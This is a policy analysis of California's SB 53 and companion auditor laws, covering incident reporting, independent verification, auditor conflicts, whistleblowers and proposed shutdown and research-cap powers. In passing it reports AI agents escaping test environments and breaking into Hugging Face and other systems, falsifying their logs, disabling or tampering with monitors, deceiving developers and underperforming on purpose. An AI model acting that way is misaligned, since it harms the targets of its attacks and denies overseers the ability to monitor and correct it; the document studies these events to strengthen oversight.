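Most of this would fit on one page. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies send a simple notice during an emergency and a fuller report afterwards, so that engineers can deal with the problem first. The fuller report could cover how hard it was to escape the test environment, which safeguards were off, whether there were earlier warnings, and what the company will change before it resumes testing.

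The statute lists what the form must include and does not forbid additions, so Cal OES could probably add these questions now. Companies might decline to answer them, because the agency has no express power to demand more than the act requires.

Officials would also have to decide what counts as one incident, which Sidhu and colleagues list among the field's unsolved problems. The Hugging Face attack could count as one incident, 700 if officials counted agents, or 17,600 if they counted hacking actions. A sensible rule would be one report for each underlying cause, with separate fields for the number of agents and victims. Otherwise a company could combine incidents to make its record look better, or an official could split them to make it look worse.

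### The office behind the portal

The portal belongs to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, the part of Cal OES that coordinates the state's response to cyberattacks. It shares threat information with federal, local and tribal governments, universities and companies, and assesses risks to critical infrastructure. Its staff therefore already know whom to call if a model attacks a water system, but it is less clear that they have experience judging whether a model has deceived its developer.

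The state has started to add that expertise. On 7 July, two days before the attack on Hugging Face began, the California Council on Science and Technology announced that it had placed AI science advisers in two state agencies (Friedrich, 2026, *CCST Launches California AI Science Residency Program on Frontier AI Safety*). Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, started at Cal OES in June, and Justin Norman started at the Department of Technology the same month.

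Chen's responsibilities include critical safety incidents and the risks of models that companies use internally. At METR, he contributed to a catalogue of cases in which AI agents acted beyond their operators' intent, which is close to ideal preparation for reading these reports. But one adviser with such broad responsibilities can't provide the round-the-clock coverage of an on-call team.

On 10 August Newsom also announced an AI cyber defence programme in the centre to help find software vulnerabilities, protect networks and respond to incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed it at the hearing that day. Both companies already offer states tools, training or free computing credits, and Guru said California's security operations centre had used Anthropic's models to find 40 vulnerabilities. This help is valuable, though the state may find it uncomfortable to rely on companies whose accidents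 it has to assess.

Cal OES's page about the law gives no count of the reports received. The agency's first annual report may include one, but the act requires that report to cover only incidents the agency has reviewed, so the figures could omit reports from the public that nobody reviews. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

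### Whether the definition is too narrow

Arnold and Llerena argue that if companies report only events that kill people or do enormous damage, the state learns little that it would not have found out anyway. The deception clause avoids this problem, but it requires a company to decide whether its model was deceptive and whether the incident demonstrates greater catastrophic risk before it knows whether to report. A report is supposed to help answer those questions.

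They would base the reporting duty on what is most likely to change the government's understanding of the risks. They would include surprising events, signs of advanced biological or cyber capabilities, and failures of safety or security. Theft of a model or loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. This describes what the state needs to know well, but a company's lawyers would struggle to apply it because people disagree about what is surprising. A short list of events would be easier to enforce: a model enters someone else's system without permission, escapes a test environment or tampers with its monitoring, or someone steals its weights. That list would have covered the attack on Hugging Face and the Claude break-ins that involved frontier models, but not the false tip or GPT-6 Astra's underperformance.

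OpenAI has proposed a narrower change, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It wants the law to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This is not a reporting requirement, but it would help because a company that monitors its models is more likely to discover an incident, which starts the 15-day reporting period.

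A broader duty could bring in more reports than a small office can review. Sidhu and colleagues warn that large numbers of alerts already burden the people who check them inside companies, and the same could happen at Cal OES. In a statement quoted by CBS News, Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". If five developers each filed 80 notices a year, the agency would receive about eight a week. A small team could handle that if most notices were one page long and only a few led to an investigation.

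The public could send far more reports, because anyone who has had a disturbing conversation with a chatbot can use the portal. That burden exists under the present law, and narrowing developers' reporting duty would not reduce it.

A broader duty might also discourage companies from looking for problems. Anthropic voluntarily searched its old test logs and published what it found. If it had risked a million-dollar penalty for each late or incomplete report, its lawyers might have advised against the search. The Legislature could protect companies that promptly report what they find and reserve penalties for those that hide incidents. Arnold and Llerena would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports, which makes sense for minor events, but the state couldn't triage urgent ones reported that way.

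Some expansion now seems likely. The Governor's panel recommended it in November, and CalMatters reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work quickly with the Legislature to write "full incident reporting" into law.

### No duty to investigate or keep evidence

The state laws require developers to report incidents but do not say what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep, as LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*. A wider definition of an incident would not fill this gap, and SB 53's five-year rule for keeping unredacted documents does not cover the logs of a model that has attacked someone.

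Evidence about AI agents is easy to lose and hard to reconstruct. According to John Lindsay, who works on security at OpenAI, the company's outside partners had to go through billions of agent actions after the Hugging Face attack. Some of the agents had falsified their logs, so investigators needed other records to compare them with. Sidhu and colleagues recommend recording what the agents did, what permissions they had, and who approved the safeguards. Investigators can use the approval records to tell whether an accident came from a model's behaviour or a manager's decision.

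OpenAI also controlled the scope of the independent investigation. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had detected irregular activity in May. The two groups agreed not to investigate how effective OpenAI's safeguards and response had been. Outsiders can learn a lot about the agents from such an investigation, but much less about the company. Nathan Calvin of Encode said these limits left open "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it".

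Existing law fills part of the gap. American courts generally expect a company to preserve relevant evidence once it can foresee a lawsuit, and OpenAI could foresee one after July. A large developer must also keep its logs if it promises to in its framework. Neither rule helps much when the company has made no such promise and nobody outside it knows about the incident.

Keeping everything would be expensive, and logs can contain users' private conversations. The Legislature could avoid most of the cost by requiring developers only to save the relevant logs, permissions and internal messages for a year or two after discovering a reportable incident, and to write down what caused it. Cal OES would not have to read these records routinely, so the duty would add little work for a small office. If a similar incident happened at another company six months later, the evidence needed to compare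 the two would still exist.

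## Who checks what the companies say

Nearly everything California learns under SB 53 comes from the developers, who often also run the tests behind their documents. Singer and colleagues describe an approach that "empowers" officials to verify companies' claims, which is accurate only if those officials can find out when a document is wrong.

### What verification means

If a company reports publicly that its monitors catch 95 percent of its internal models' attempts to tamper with training code, that is disclosure. The test that produced the figure is an evaluation, which measures what a model or a safeguard does under set conditions.

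An audit compares a company's conduct with a stated standard, such as its own framework. An auditor might read the logs to see whether the company ran its monitoring test every month, as it had promised. The company could pass that audit even if the test was badly designed and did not resemble real sabotage, because the auditor would only be checking that the test took place.

Verification means establishing whether a company's claim is true using evidence the company does not control. Here a verifier would plant its own sabotage attempts without warning the monitoring team and count how many the team caught. Evaluations and audits can both contribute if someone independent carries them out with enough access.

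How much access a verifier needs depends on the claim. Suppose a company says its monitors catch 95 percent of attempts. If the verifier plants 20 attempts and the monitors catch 17, or 85 percent, the company could still be right, because monitors that catch 95 percent would do that badly or worse about one time in 13. If the verifier plants 200 attempts and the monitors catch 170, also 85 percent, the company's figure is almost certainly wrong.

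SB 53 requires neither independent audits, which check whether developers comply with their frameworks, nor independent evaluations, which examine the models themselves. According to Ya Libnan's *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), a repost of an Axios story, Illinois requires a third party to audit developers' compliance each year. A Massachusetts Senate bill would require independent model evaluations every four months.

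### What officials can demand

The Attorney General can demand much more from a company than Cal OES can, but most of that power comes from older law. California's Government Code lets the head of a state department subpoena records, ask written questions and take testimony on matters within the department's jurisdiction. Attorneys general use this power to investigate companies before suing them. They don't have to prove a violation first, although a company can ask a court to reject a demand that is irrelevant or too broad.

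| Evidence | Cal OES | Attorney General |
|---|---|---|
| Published frameworks and transparency reports | Can read them | Can read them |
| Passages that a company has redacted | No express right to see them | Can subpoena them |
| Internal-use summaries | Receives them | Can subpoena the company's copy or ask Cal OES |
| Incident reports | Receives them | Can subpoena the company's copy, and Cal OES may pass reports on |
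| Test logs, emails and staff testimony | No express power to demand them | Can subpoena them |
| Independent tests of a model | No express power to run them | Could ask a court for access after suing |

The last row would be the hardest to use. California's evidence-gathering rules let one side in a lawsuit ask to test the other side's property and electronic records, but a developer would strongly resist letting a state expert test an unreleased model.

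A subpoena also helps only an official who already suspects something. If the company's monitors actually catch only 70 percent of attempts, its published documents may not show it, and the confidential summary would repeat the 95 percent figure. The Attorney General would have no reason to ask for the test logs until an employee called, a journalist published a story or an accident happened.

The known problems of 2026 came to light in roughly that way. Outsiders such as the Midas Project, Hugging Face and METR found some of them, and Anthropic found others in its own logs. No state official found any of them by using SB 53. Officials may have found other problems and kept them confidential, but on the public evidence "empowers" is too strong. SB 53 lets the state punish a false claim about catastrophic risk, but the state usually has to learn from someone else that the claim is false.

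### The criticism that the law trusts without verifying

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) took its best evidence for this criticism from the expert report that SB 53 was meant to implement. Bommasani and colleagues had written that "transparency alone is insufficient", citing the tobacco industry, which distorted public understanding even though evidence of harm was available. They concluded that "independent verification mechanisms are necessary to validate industry claims", but legislators adopted disclosure without those mechanisms.

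According to the California Assembly, an earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to address opponents' concerns. ARI expects that without audits the state will enforce the law only in "fairly egregious cases".

ARI also says that a company could discover a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on the market and have no duty under SB 53 to reduce it. This is slightly overstated, because the company would have to do whatever it promised in its framework, though that might be very little.

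Defenders of the law can reply that deterrence works without routine inspection. Officials don't check most advertisements before they appear, but companies have reason to keep them honest because a lie can lead to a subpoena and a lawsuit. An executive who approves a false safety figure has to worry that any employee who knows the real one could report it. Defenders can add that in 2025 California had no system for recognising competent AI auditors, and that the deleted audits would not have begun for more than four years.

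The reply is convincing about dishonesty, but it doesn't address honest mistakes. If a company sincerely but wrongly claims that its monitors catch 95 percent of sabotage, it hasn't lied, and its employees have nothing to report. If its belief was also reasonable, the claim doesn't violate the law. Only an independent test would reveal the true figure. Anthropic made this kind of mistake about internet access in its security tests.

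### Who counts as a whistleblower

When a company knows that its claims are false, its employees are most likely to give the Attorney General a reason to investigate. SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the act.

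The act protects covered employees' disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not mention journalists. According to the digest in the California Legislature's *SB 53*, these employees' reports are exempt from the state's open-records law, so a company cannot use a records request to find out who complained.

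Some invented cases show how far the protection reaches:

- The head of a bioweapons testing team tells the Attorney General that the company hid a dangerous result. SB 53 protects her.
- An engineer who maintains the company's servers finds that someone has deleted safety logs. He is probably not a covered employee. California's general whistleblower law would still protect him if he reasonably believed that the deletion broke the law and he told a government agency or his manager.
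- The same engineer reports a grave danger that breaks no law. Neither statute clearly protects him.
- A contractor whose job is to attack the model's safeguards finds that they fail. SB 53 does not protect her, because she is not an employee.
- A safety researcher gives the bioweapons result to a newspaper. He is a covered employee, but a newspaper is not on the list.

The general law covers employees in any role, which limits the harm of the narrow definition. SB 53 adds protection for reporting dangers that don't violate the law, which is valuable because the act makes so little illegal. Employees outside the safety team don't get this added protection.

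The bill lost its protection for contractors during the summer of 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis described protection for employees and contractors, but its September analysis mentioned only employees. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, is less critical, calling the protection "relatively good" and a low priority for new legislation.

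Moses is right that employees who qualify have strong rights, including a favourable burden of proof if they sue, but Winshell's complaint is about who qualifies. Leaving out outside testers is a serious omission, because they often know exactly how a safeguard fails and the company can end their contract more easily than it can dismiss an employee.

Former employees raise a similar problem, because SB 53 refers to employees, not people who have left. CalMatters reported that a researcher resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 while warning that the technology could "kill all humans". A public warning is also outside the act's list of protected disclosures. CalMatters does not report any retaliation, but a company can still hurt someone who has resigned, for instance by suing over a confidentiality agreement or withholding shares. Newsom's expert panel has since recommended protecting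 contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters.

Even a wider definition would have limits. If only four people know the real monitoring figure, the company can easily guess which of them reported it.

### Two laws about auditors

California's SB 813 and AB 1405, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, regulate auditors, but neither requires a developer to hire one. The CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* wrongly suggests that the laws made audits compulsory.

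From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" to register with the state's Government Operations Agency. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must describe their methods to the agency and keep their evidence for at least ten years. In each audit report, they must list any deficiencies, state whether the company followed its internal safety rules, and disclose important gaps in their access.

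The definition of a covered audit is narrow. It includes only audits of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor who checks whether a developer ran the tests in its SB 53 framework would have to register, but biologists who only test whether a model can help make a nerve agent probably would not, even though the public may learn more about the danger from their work. An earlier draft in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) would have covered audits of whether the system or model itself met the state's minimum safety and security requirements.

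SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier. The same agency can designate an auditor that has shown expertise in assessing AI risks as an independent verification organization, or IVO. The agency must consider whether the auditor has skilled staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. The agency must also write procedures for removing the designation, and the possible grounds include lapses in cybersecurity. Including cybersecurity is sensible because an auditor with deep access to several laboratories would be an attractive target for spies.

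The state does not routinely receive the findings under either law. Under AB 1405, the auditor gives its report to the company it audited, and the agency can obtain information if it is investigating a complaint against the auditor. Under SB 813, an IVO must report every year to the agency and the Legislature on its methods, governance and funding, but not on what it found at any company. The vetoed SB 1047 would have given the Attorney General the unredacted audit report on request, according to the California Legislature. Today the Attorney General could subpoena a report, but only if he knew it existed.

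SB 813 was stronger until late August 2026. It would have created a state commission on AI safety and had the state develop both minimum compliance standards and more advanced safety standards. BSA, which represents software companies, welcomed the 24 August amendments that removed the commission and the standards, but still called a state framework for IVOs premature. Ya Libnan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed both bills. The Senate accepted the final version of SB 813 by 37 votes to none, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which includes the enacted text. That version imposes no duty on developers, so they had little reason to oppose it.

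### What an audit is worth in court

Legislators originally planned to reward companies for undergoing audits. Suppose a state-approved organisation certifies a developer's AI model. An agent running on that model then deletes a hospital's records, a patient receives the wrong treatment, and the patient sues the developer.

In an early version of SB 813, certification was an affirmative defence, so a developer could escape liability by proving that its model was certified, even if the developer had been careless. Under a later version, certification created a rebuttable presumption, meaning the court would assume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Legislators dropped both ideas. In the enacted text, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

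An article on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, calls the exact meaning of this phrase unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. But an AB 1405 audit report has to list deficiencies, so if the auditor had warned that the agent could delete records and the developer had done nothing, the patient's lawyer could use the report against the developer.

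The provision covers only lawsuits alleging that an AI system caused harm. It would probably not help a company accused under SB 53 of publishing a false statement, since the state would not have to show that the model had harmed anyone. No audit can qualify until the state identifies the standards auditors must follow.

A cautious general counsel would therefore choose between no audit and an audit that offers some help in court but also produces a written list of the company's weaknesses. Companies confident in their safeguards may agree to an audit, while those with serious problems may decline. The public would then learn least from voluntary audits about the companies that most need checking. The article on Mondaq points to some pressure in the other direction, advising investors to ask whether a company has had an audit and whether it fixed what the auditor found.

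### The executive order of 18 September

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, directing the Government Operations Agency to work faster. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) reports the new dates.

| Step | Deadline in the statute | Deadline after the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the application requirements and criteria for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
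| Set up the register of AI auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Ban covered audits by unregistered auditors | 1 January 2029 | Unchanged |

A governor can order an agency to finish early, but the order cannot change the date on which a statute makes something illegal. The register will therefore open 13 months before auditors have to join it. Even if the agency designated an IVO on the day it published the criteria, that IVO's first annual report would not be due before May 2028. All of these deadlines fall after Newsom leaves office in January 2027. His successor, Xavier Becerra, could revoke the order, which would restore the later dates in the statutes.

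The order also asked state agencies to consider stronger measures, including two on verification. According to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*, one would place an IVO inside each frontier laboratory for regular audits and evaluations, and the other would have IVOs set adequate standards for verifying the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies already file. In November, the agencies went further and recommended compulsory testing, which the next section discusses.

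A verifier who works inside the company could examine logs the day something goes wrong, rather than months later and only those the company selects. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at nuclear power plants for similar reasons. Those inspectors work for the government, whereas an IVO would be a private organisation that the company might be paying. SB 813 also includes a test of whether an IVO avoids "operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses. An auditor who works in the company's offices and on its computers would need a contract that strongly protects the auditor's independence to pass that test.

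### Auditors who need the companies

An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. AB 1405 has further rules for every registered auditor. An auditor may not assess its own work. Its staff may not seek a job with the company during the audit, and it may not assign anyone who, as an employee of the company within the past 12 months, had real responsibility for the subject of the audit.

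An earlier version of AB 1405 would have made auditors wait 12 months before working for a company they had audited. The enacted law has no waiting period, so an auditor could sign a favourable report on a company and immediately apply for a job there.

These rules also don't address repeat business. Suppose an auditor charges $500,000 a year regardless of what it finds. If one harsh report leads the company to hire another auditor, the first loses $2 million in fees over the next four years. The arrangement is legal because no payment depends on an audit's result, but the auditor still has a strong reason to be lenient.

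Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, so that the laboratories will want to keep working with them, CalMatters reports. Even an evaluator that charged nothing would feel this pressure, because only the laboratories can give it access to their unreleased models and internal records. The testimony is unusually good evidence that the pressure exists, since METR gains nothing from making its own work look less independent, but it does not show that METR or anyone else has softened a finding.

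The Governor's panel recommends licensing auditors and revoking the licences of those who lose their independence or expertise. Losing a licence would hurt an auditor far more than losing one client. But the state would first have to recognise a lenient audit, which is hard because an audit that overlooks a problem looks much like an audit of a company that has none. Officials would need to repeat part of the work on a random sample of audits to tell the two apart.

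The panel also suggests that California consider having officials assign auditors to companies. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and three other economists, provides evidence from another industry that this can work. It describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private firms to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other teams repeat some of the measurements. The auditors became much more truthful, and the factories then polluted less.

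The Gujarat experiment changed several things at once, so its results don't isolate the effect of randomly assigning auditors. Pollution is also easier to check, because a second team can measure the same chimney, whereas two competent teams could reasonably disagree about whether a model would sabotage its successor. Gujarat had many firms that could measure smoke, but California may find only a handful of organisations able to assess a frontier AI lab. A company could also obstruct an assigned auditor by answering slowly and granting poor access, so auditors would need a legal right to see its models and records.

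The panel's proposed surcharge on audit fees would not make auditors more independent, because the money would go to CalCompute, the planned public computing cluster. While audits remain voluntary, the surcharge would also make them slightly more expensive and so less attractive. Paying auditors from a common fund, financed by a levy on all large developers, would be closer to what worked in Gujarat.

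California can take some smaller steps without waiting for the Legislature. AB 1405 lets the Government Operations Agency adopt additional standards of independence. The agency could restore the 12-month wait before an auditor joins a client, or limit how many years in a row an auditor may assess the same company. American accounting rules already require the lead partner on a public company's audit to step aside after five years. The additional standards would mostly not apply to licensed accountants who follow their profession's rules, since AB 1405 already treats them as meeting its standards.

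SB 53 does not protect an auditor's employee who tells the Attorney General about a catastrophic danger at a client, because that employee does not work for the developer. AB 1405 protects auditors' employees who report that their own firm has broken the auditing rules, but not those who report a danger at a client. The panel's proposal to cover contractors might close this gap, but only if legislators define "contractor" to include a contractor's employees.

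Having the state assign auditors is the most promising answer to the pressure Saurous described, but it is also the answer that most depends on new legislation. As long as audits are voluntary, a developer can refuse the auditor the state assigns.

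## Whether evidence should come before binding rules

Singer and colleagues do not claim that SB 53 is enough. They defend it as the right law to start with, and their argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI changes so quickly that lawmakers must make decisions before they have good evidence.
2. Rules written too early may entrench policies that don't work.
3. Waiting may leave society exposed to serious harm.
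4. Companies hold much of the expertise needed to manage the risks.
5. If companies must disclose their practices and officials can check them, the state will get the evidence it lacks.
6. A transparency law is therefore a good first step, and its results can inform later laws.

"Trust but Verify" says that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter" and that California will still need a stronger system for evaluating models, fuller information about serious incidents, and a response to recursive self-improvement. The report's summary sets no timetable for these, and most of the disagreement is about how long the state should gather evidence before adopting binding rules.

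### Where the argument comes from

The argument first appeared in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* of June 2025. Bommasani and colleagues took the phrase "evidence dilemma" from the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, a review by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Bengio's group warned that early measures "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary", while waiting could "leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible". Singer and colleagues have since added that ineffective policies may become entrenched. That strengthens the case for caution, because a useless rule does more damage when legislators can't easily repeal it.

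In a 2025 report, Bommasani and colleagues sorted AI's risks by the evidence for them. Scams, biased decisions and privacy violations were already well documented. The evidence on AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control was growing but unclear. Some experts thought such risks were decades away, and others thought large-scale harm could come within months. The report therefore recommended policies that generate evidence, such as public disclosure, access for outside researchers and reports of harm after a model's release.

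Bommasani and colleagues count simulations, forecasts and history as evidence, so they do not think the state should wait for a disaster. They point out that nobody has to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. They also see lock-in as a reason to hurry, because some technical decisions from the internet's early years persisted even as their risks emerged. They therefore want policymakers to consider safety from the start. TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’* quotes their warning that the opportunity to set up effective governance "may not remain open indefinitely".

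Some critics saw Newsom's request for evidence as a way of stalling. In his letter vetoing SB 1047, he wrote that a California law "must be based on empirical evidence and science". In *California Governor’s Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, Stein and Harris (2025) compare his decision to commission a report with the delaying tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies. They also complain that the report barely considered whether injured people should be able to sue AI companies.

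The comparison is too harsh, since Newsom signed SB 53 about three months after the report came out. But the stronger measures in the bill he had vetoed, such as the kill switch and outside testing, did not reappear until the November 2026 recommendations. CalMatters's list of those recommendations still does not include liability.

### When it pays to wait

A calculation with invented figures shows why lock-in matters. Suppose a safety rule would cost companies $40 million a year and has a 50 percent chance of working. If it works, it cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident by one percentage point, which is worth $100 million a year, or $60 million after costs. If it doesn't, the $40 million is wasted. As long as nobody knows whether the rule works, its expected gain is $10 million a year.

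Suppose also that one year of evidence would settle the question. Over ten years, the choices compare like this:

| Choice | Expected gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| Adopt the rule now, and repeal it after a year if it doesn't work | $280 million |
| Wait a year for evidence, and adopt the rule only if it works | $270 million |
| Adopt the rule now, with no way to repeal it | $100 million |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, and adopt the rule anyway | $90 million |

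The first figure is $10 million for the first year plus a 50 percent chance of gaining $60 million in each of the other nine years. Acting now is slightly better than waiting if legislators can repeal the rule, and much worse if they can't. If the possible accident would cost more than $44 billion, acting now is better even when the rule is permanent.

Nobody knows the real figures, but the example shows what the disagreement depends on. The case for waiting is strong when a rule would be hard to undo and useful evidence is on its way, but weak when the possible harm is enormous or the rule is easy to undo.

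SB 53's first year gives little reason to expect the law to supply the evidence quickly, because most of what the public knows about the incidents of 2026 came from other sources.

### What the November recommendations would change

Supporters of immediate binding rules argue that much of the missing evidence now exists. Singer and colleagues themselves write that once-hypothetical risks have become "serious, documented concerns". The break-ins by escaped AI agents are strong evidence that companies can lose control of their models. They are weaker evidence about how to prevent this, because legislators can't tell from a test environment's failure which safety standard would have prevented it. The break-ins also have little bearing on the risk of biological weapons.

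The recommendations that Newsom released on 18 November go well beyond disclosure. They appear in an 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the Government Operations Agency prepared in consultation with Cal OES and outside experts, according to UA.News. Random Lengths News names four experts, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on AI alignment and regulatory design.

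Rob Wiblin makes the fullest public case for the plan. He hosts a podcast at 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers tackling major global problems. The table draws on his account and the news reports.

| Subject | SB 53 today | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Each large developer writes its own framework | The state sets minimum standards for safety, security and transparency |
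| Testing | No independent testing required | State-licensed evaluators assess models during training, development and deployment, and give the state unredacted findings |
| Burden of proof | The state must prove a violation | The company must prove that it complies; if it can't, a court can make proof a condition of further development |
| Incidents | Report within 15 days, in most cases only after actual harm | Report most incidents within 48 hours, including any loss of control, even if it injures nobody |
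| Shutdown | No duty to prepare for one, and no state power to order one | Companies test a shutdown plan and an evaluator checks it; the state can order a shutdown in an emergency |
| AI research done by AI | Confidential summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use | Companies report quarterly how they divide their computing power; the state can cap the share that goes to AI-run research |
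| Whistleblowers | Protects employees responsible for safety risks | Protects contractors and former employees too |
| CalCompute | Unfunded | A surcharge on audit fees pays for it |

To order a shutdown, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that humans will lose control, according to UA.News. Saxena, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, adds that the power applies only when the developer cannot or will not contain the danger. An order would take effect at once, but the company could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that works and lift the order once the danger has passed. Cal OES would then investigate what went wrong.

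The power to order a shutdown would probably not have stopped the July attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI learned only afterwards that its own agents were responsible. Such an order would be more useful when a company knows about a danger but disputes how serious it is, for instance if a model keeps disabling its monitors but the company wants to finish training it. An order also couldn't recall stolen copies of a model or copies the company had let anyone download.

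### The argument that time is short

Wiblin supports the plan mainly because he thinks there is little time left. He cites evidence that AI systems could begin doing essentially all the work of developing their successors as early as summer 2027. Progress might then run at two to 20 times its present speed. He concludes that any limits need to be in place within three to six months, or nine at most.

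He thinks California is the government most likely to manage this. Its governor and Legislature broadly agree, whereas supporters of a federal law would have to overcome a presidential veto. The leading companies also couldn't move all their researchers out of the state within a few months.

His defence of the burden of proof challenges the "trust" in "trust but verify". Singer and colleagues would let companies design their own safety practices because they have the expertise. But if a company understands its model best, it is also best able to prove that the model meets a standard. Expertise is a good reason to consult companies about the rules, but a much weaker reason to let them decide how much risk is acceptable.

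The forecast is the least certain part of Wiblin's case. The autumn figures from OpenAI and METR on automated research are compatible with both full automation in 2027 and a much slower transition. If full automation comes in 2030, legislators who rush now will have given up time to write a better law, but if they wait and it comes in 2027, they may have no chance to correct the mistake.

Other supporters of quick action make arguments that don't depend on a particular date. Nathan Calvin of Encode, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Elon abandons Trump, but AI marches on*, wants early rules to provide "breathing room to set up longer term solutions". State legislators who wrote the first AI safety laws have asked the laboratories not to wait for government. In *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*, Bores, Gounardes and Didech call for the companies to agree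 to control the pace of development, with outside verification. They expect AI to progress faster than "the current speed of government action". According to the California Senate, Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, joined the call, and the legislators stressed that an agreement would not replace legislation.

Wiblin admits that California isn't ready to carry out the whole plan. There aren't enough qualified evaluators to examine every laboratory in depth, and the agencies need money and staff. Companies might also sue, arguing that the rules violate free speech, regulate conduct outside California or allow a shutdown without due process.

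### Limits on AI that does AI research

The power to cap AI-run research is the most novel of the recommendations, and politicians and companies disagree widely about what to do instead.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, favours more information. It wants companies to publish data on how far they have automated AI research, and Congress to require transparency about how they manage the risks. It also proposes at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI models. Singer and colleagues take a similar approach to AI policy in general.

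Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing AI development on 30 November. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, his outline for legislation might make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one. It would also let the government block models that fail independent safety tests. Amodei says Anthropic has already delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He opposes a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

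Some members of Congress think this is far too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban "superintelligent" AI permanently. Representative Ro Khanna would ban self-improving AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026). But House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected calls for an emergency session on AI and warned that smothering innovation would mean losing "the race to China".

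All these limits would be hard to write into law. A cap on the share of computing power used for AI-run research, for example, would allow more of that research as the company grew. Under a 20 percent cap, a company with 100,000 chips could use 20,000 for AI-run research. If it bought another 100,000 chips, it could use 40,000.

The state would also have to decide what to count. Suppose an AI agent uses ten chips to design an experiment that then runs on another 1,000. The company could report ten chips or 1,010, depending on the definition. Wiblin warns that companies will relabel their work if the definition lets them.

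Amodei's waiting period would be easier to check. If a company finished a model on 1 January and planned to finish its successor on 1 May, a 90-day wait would leave only April for the first model to help with the second. But the company could avoid the wait by using unfinished versions of the first model, unless the law covered those too.

A ban on self-improving AI would have to distinguish AI that assists with AI research from AI that automates it. Banning all assistance would outlaw the coding tools that every laboratory now uses. If the law banned only full automation, a company might comply by having one employee approve whatever the AI proposed.

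Officials couldn't enforce a cap without knowing how companies use their computing power, so California needs the quarterly figures first. The Legislature could still create the reporting duty and the power to impose a cap in the same bill. Officials could then act as soon as they found the figures worrying, rather than asking for a new law during an emergency.

### The case for a narrow law

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, praised SB 53 soon after Newsom signed it. Its piece *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the state should collect information before writing detailed requirements, because the field has no agreed standards for dangerous behaviour. Meanwhile, companies can try different safeguards, and legislators can build rules around "demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms".

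The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, thought even SB 53 went too far. It said in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) that the bill would make developers spend significant time and resources on "hypothetical risks". That objection is now less convincing for cyberattacks. Reason's point about standards has held up better, because legislators can be confident that a model should not break into other companies' systems and still not know what test would show that it won't.

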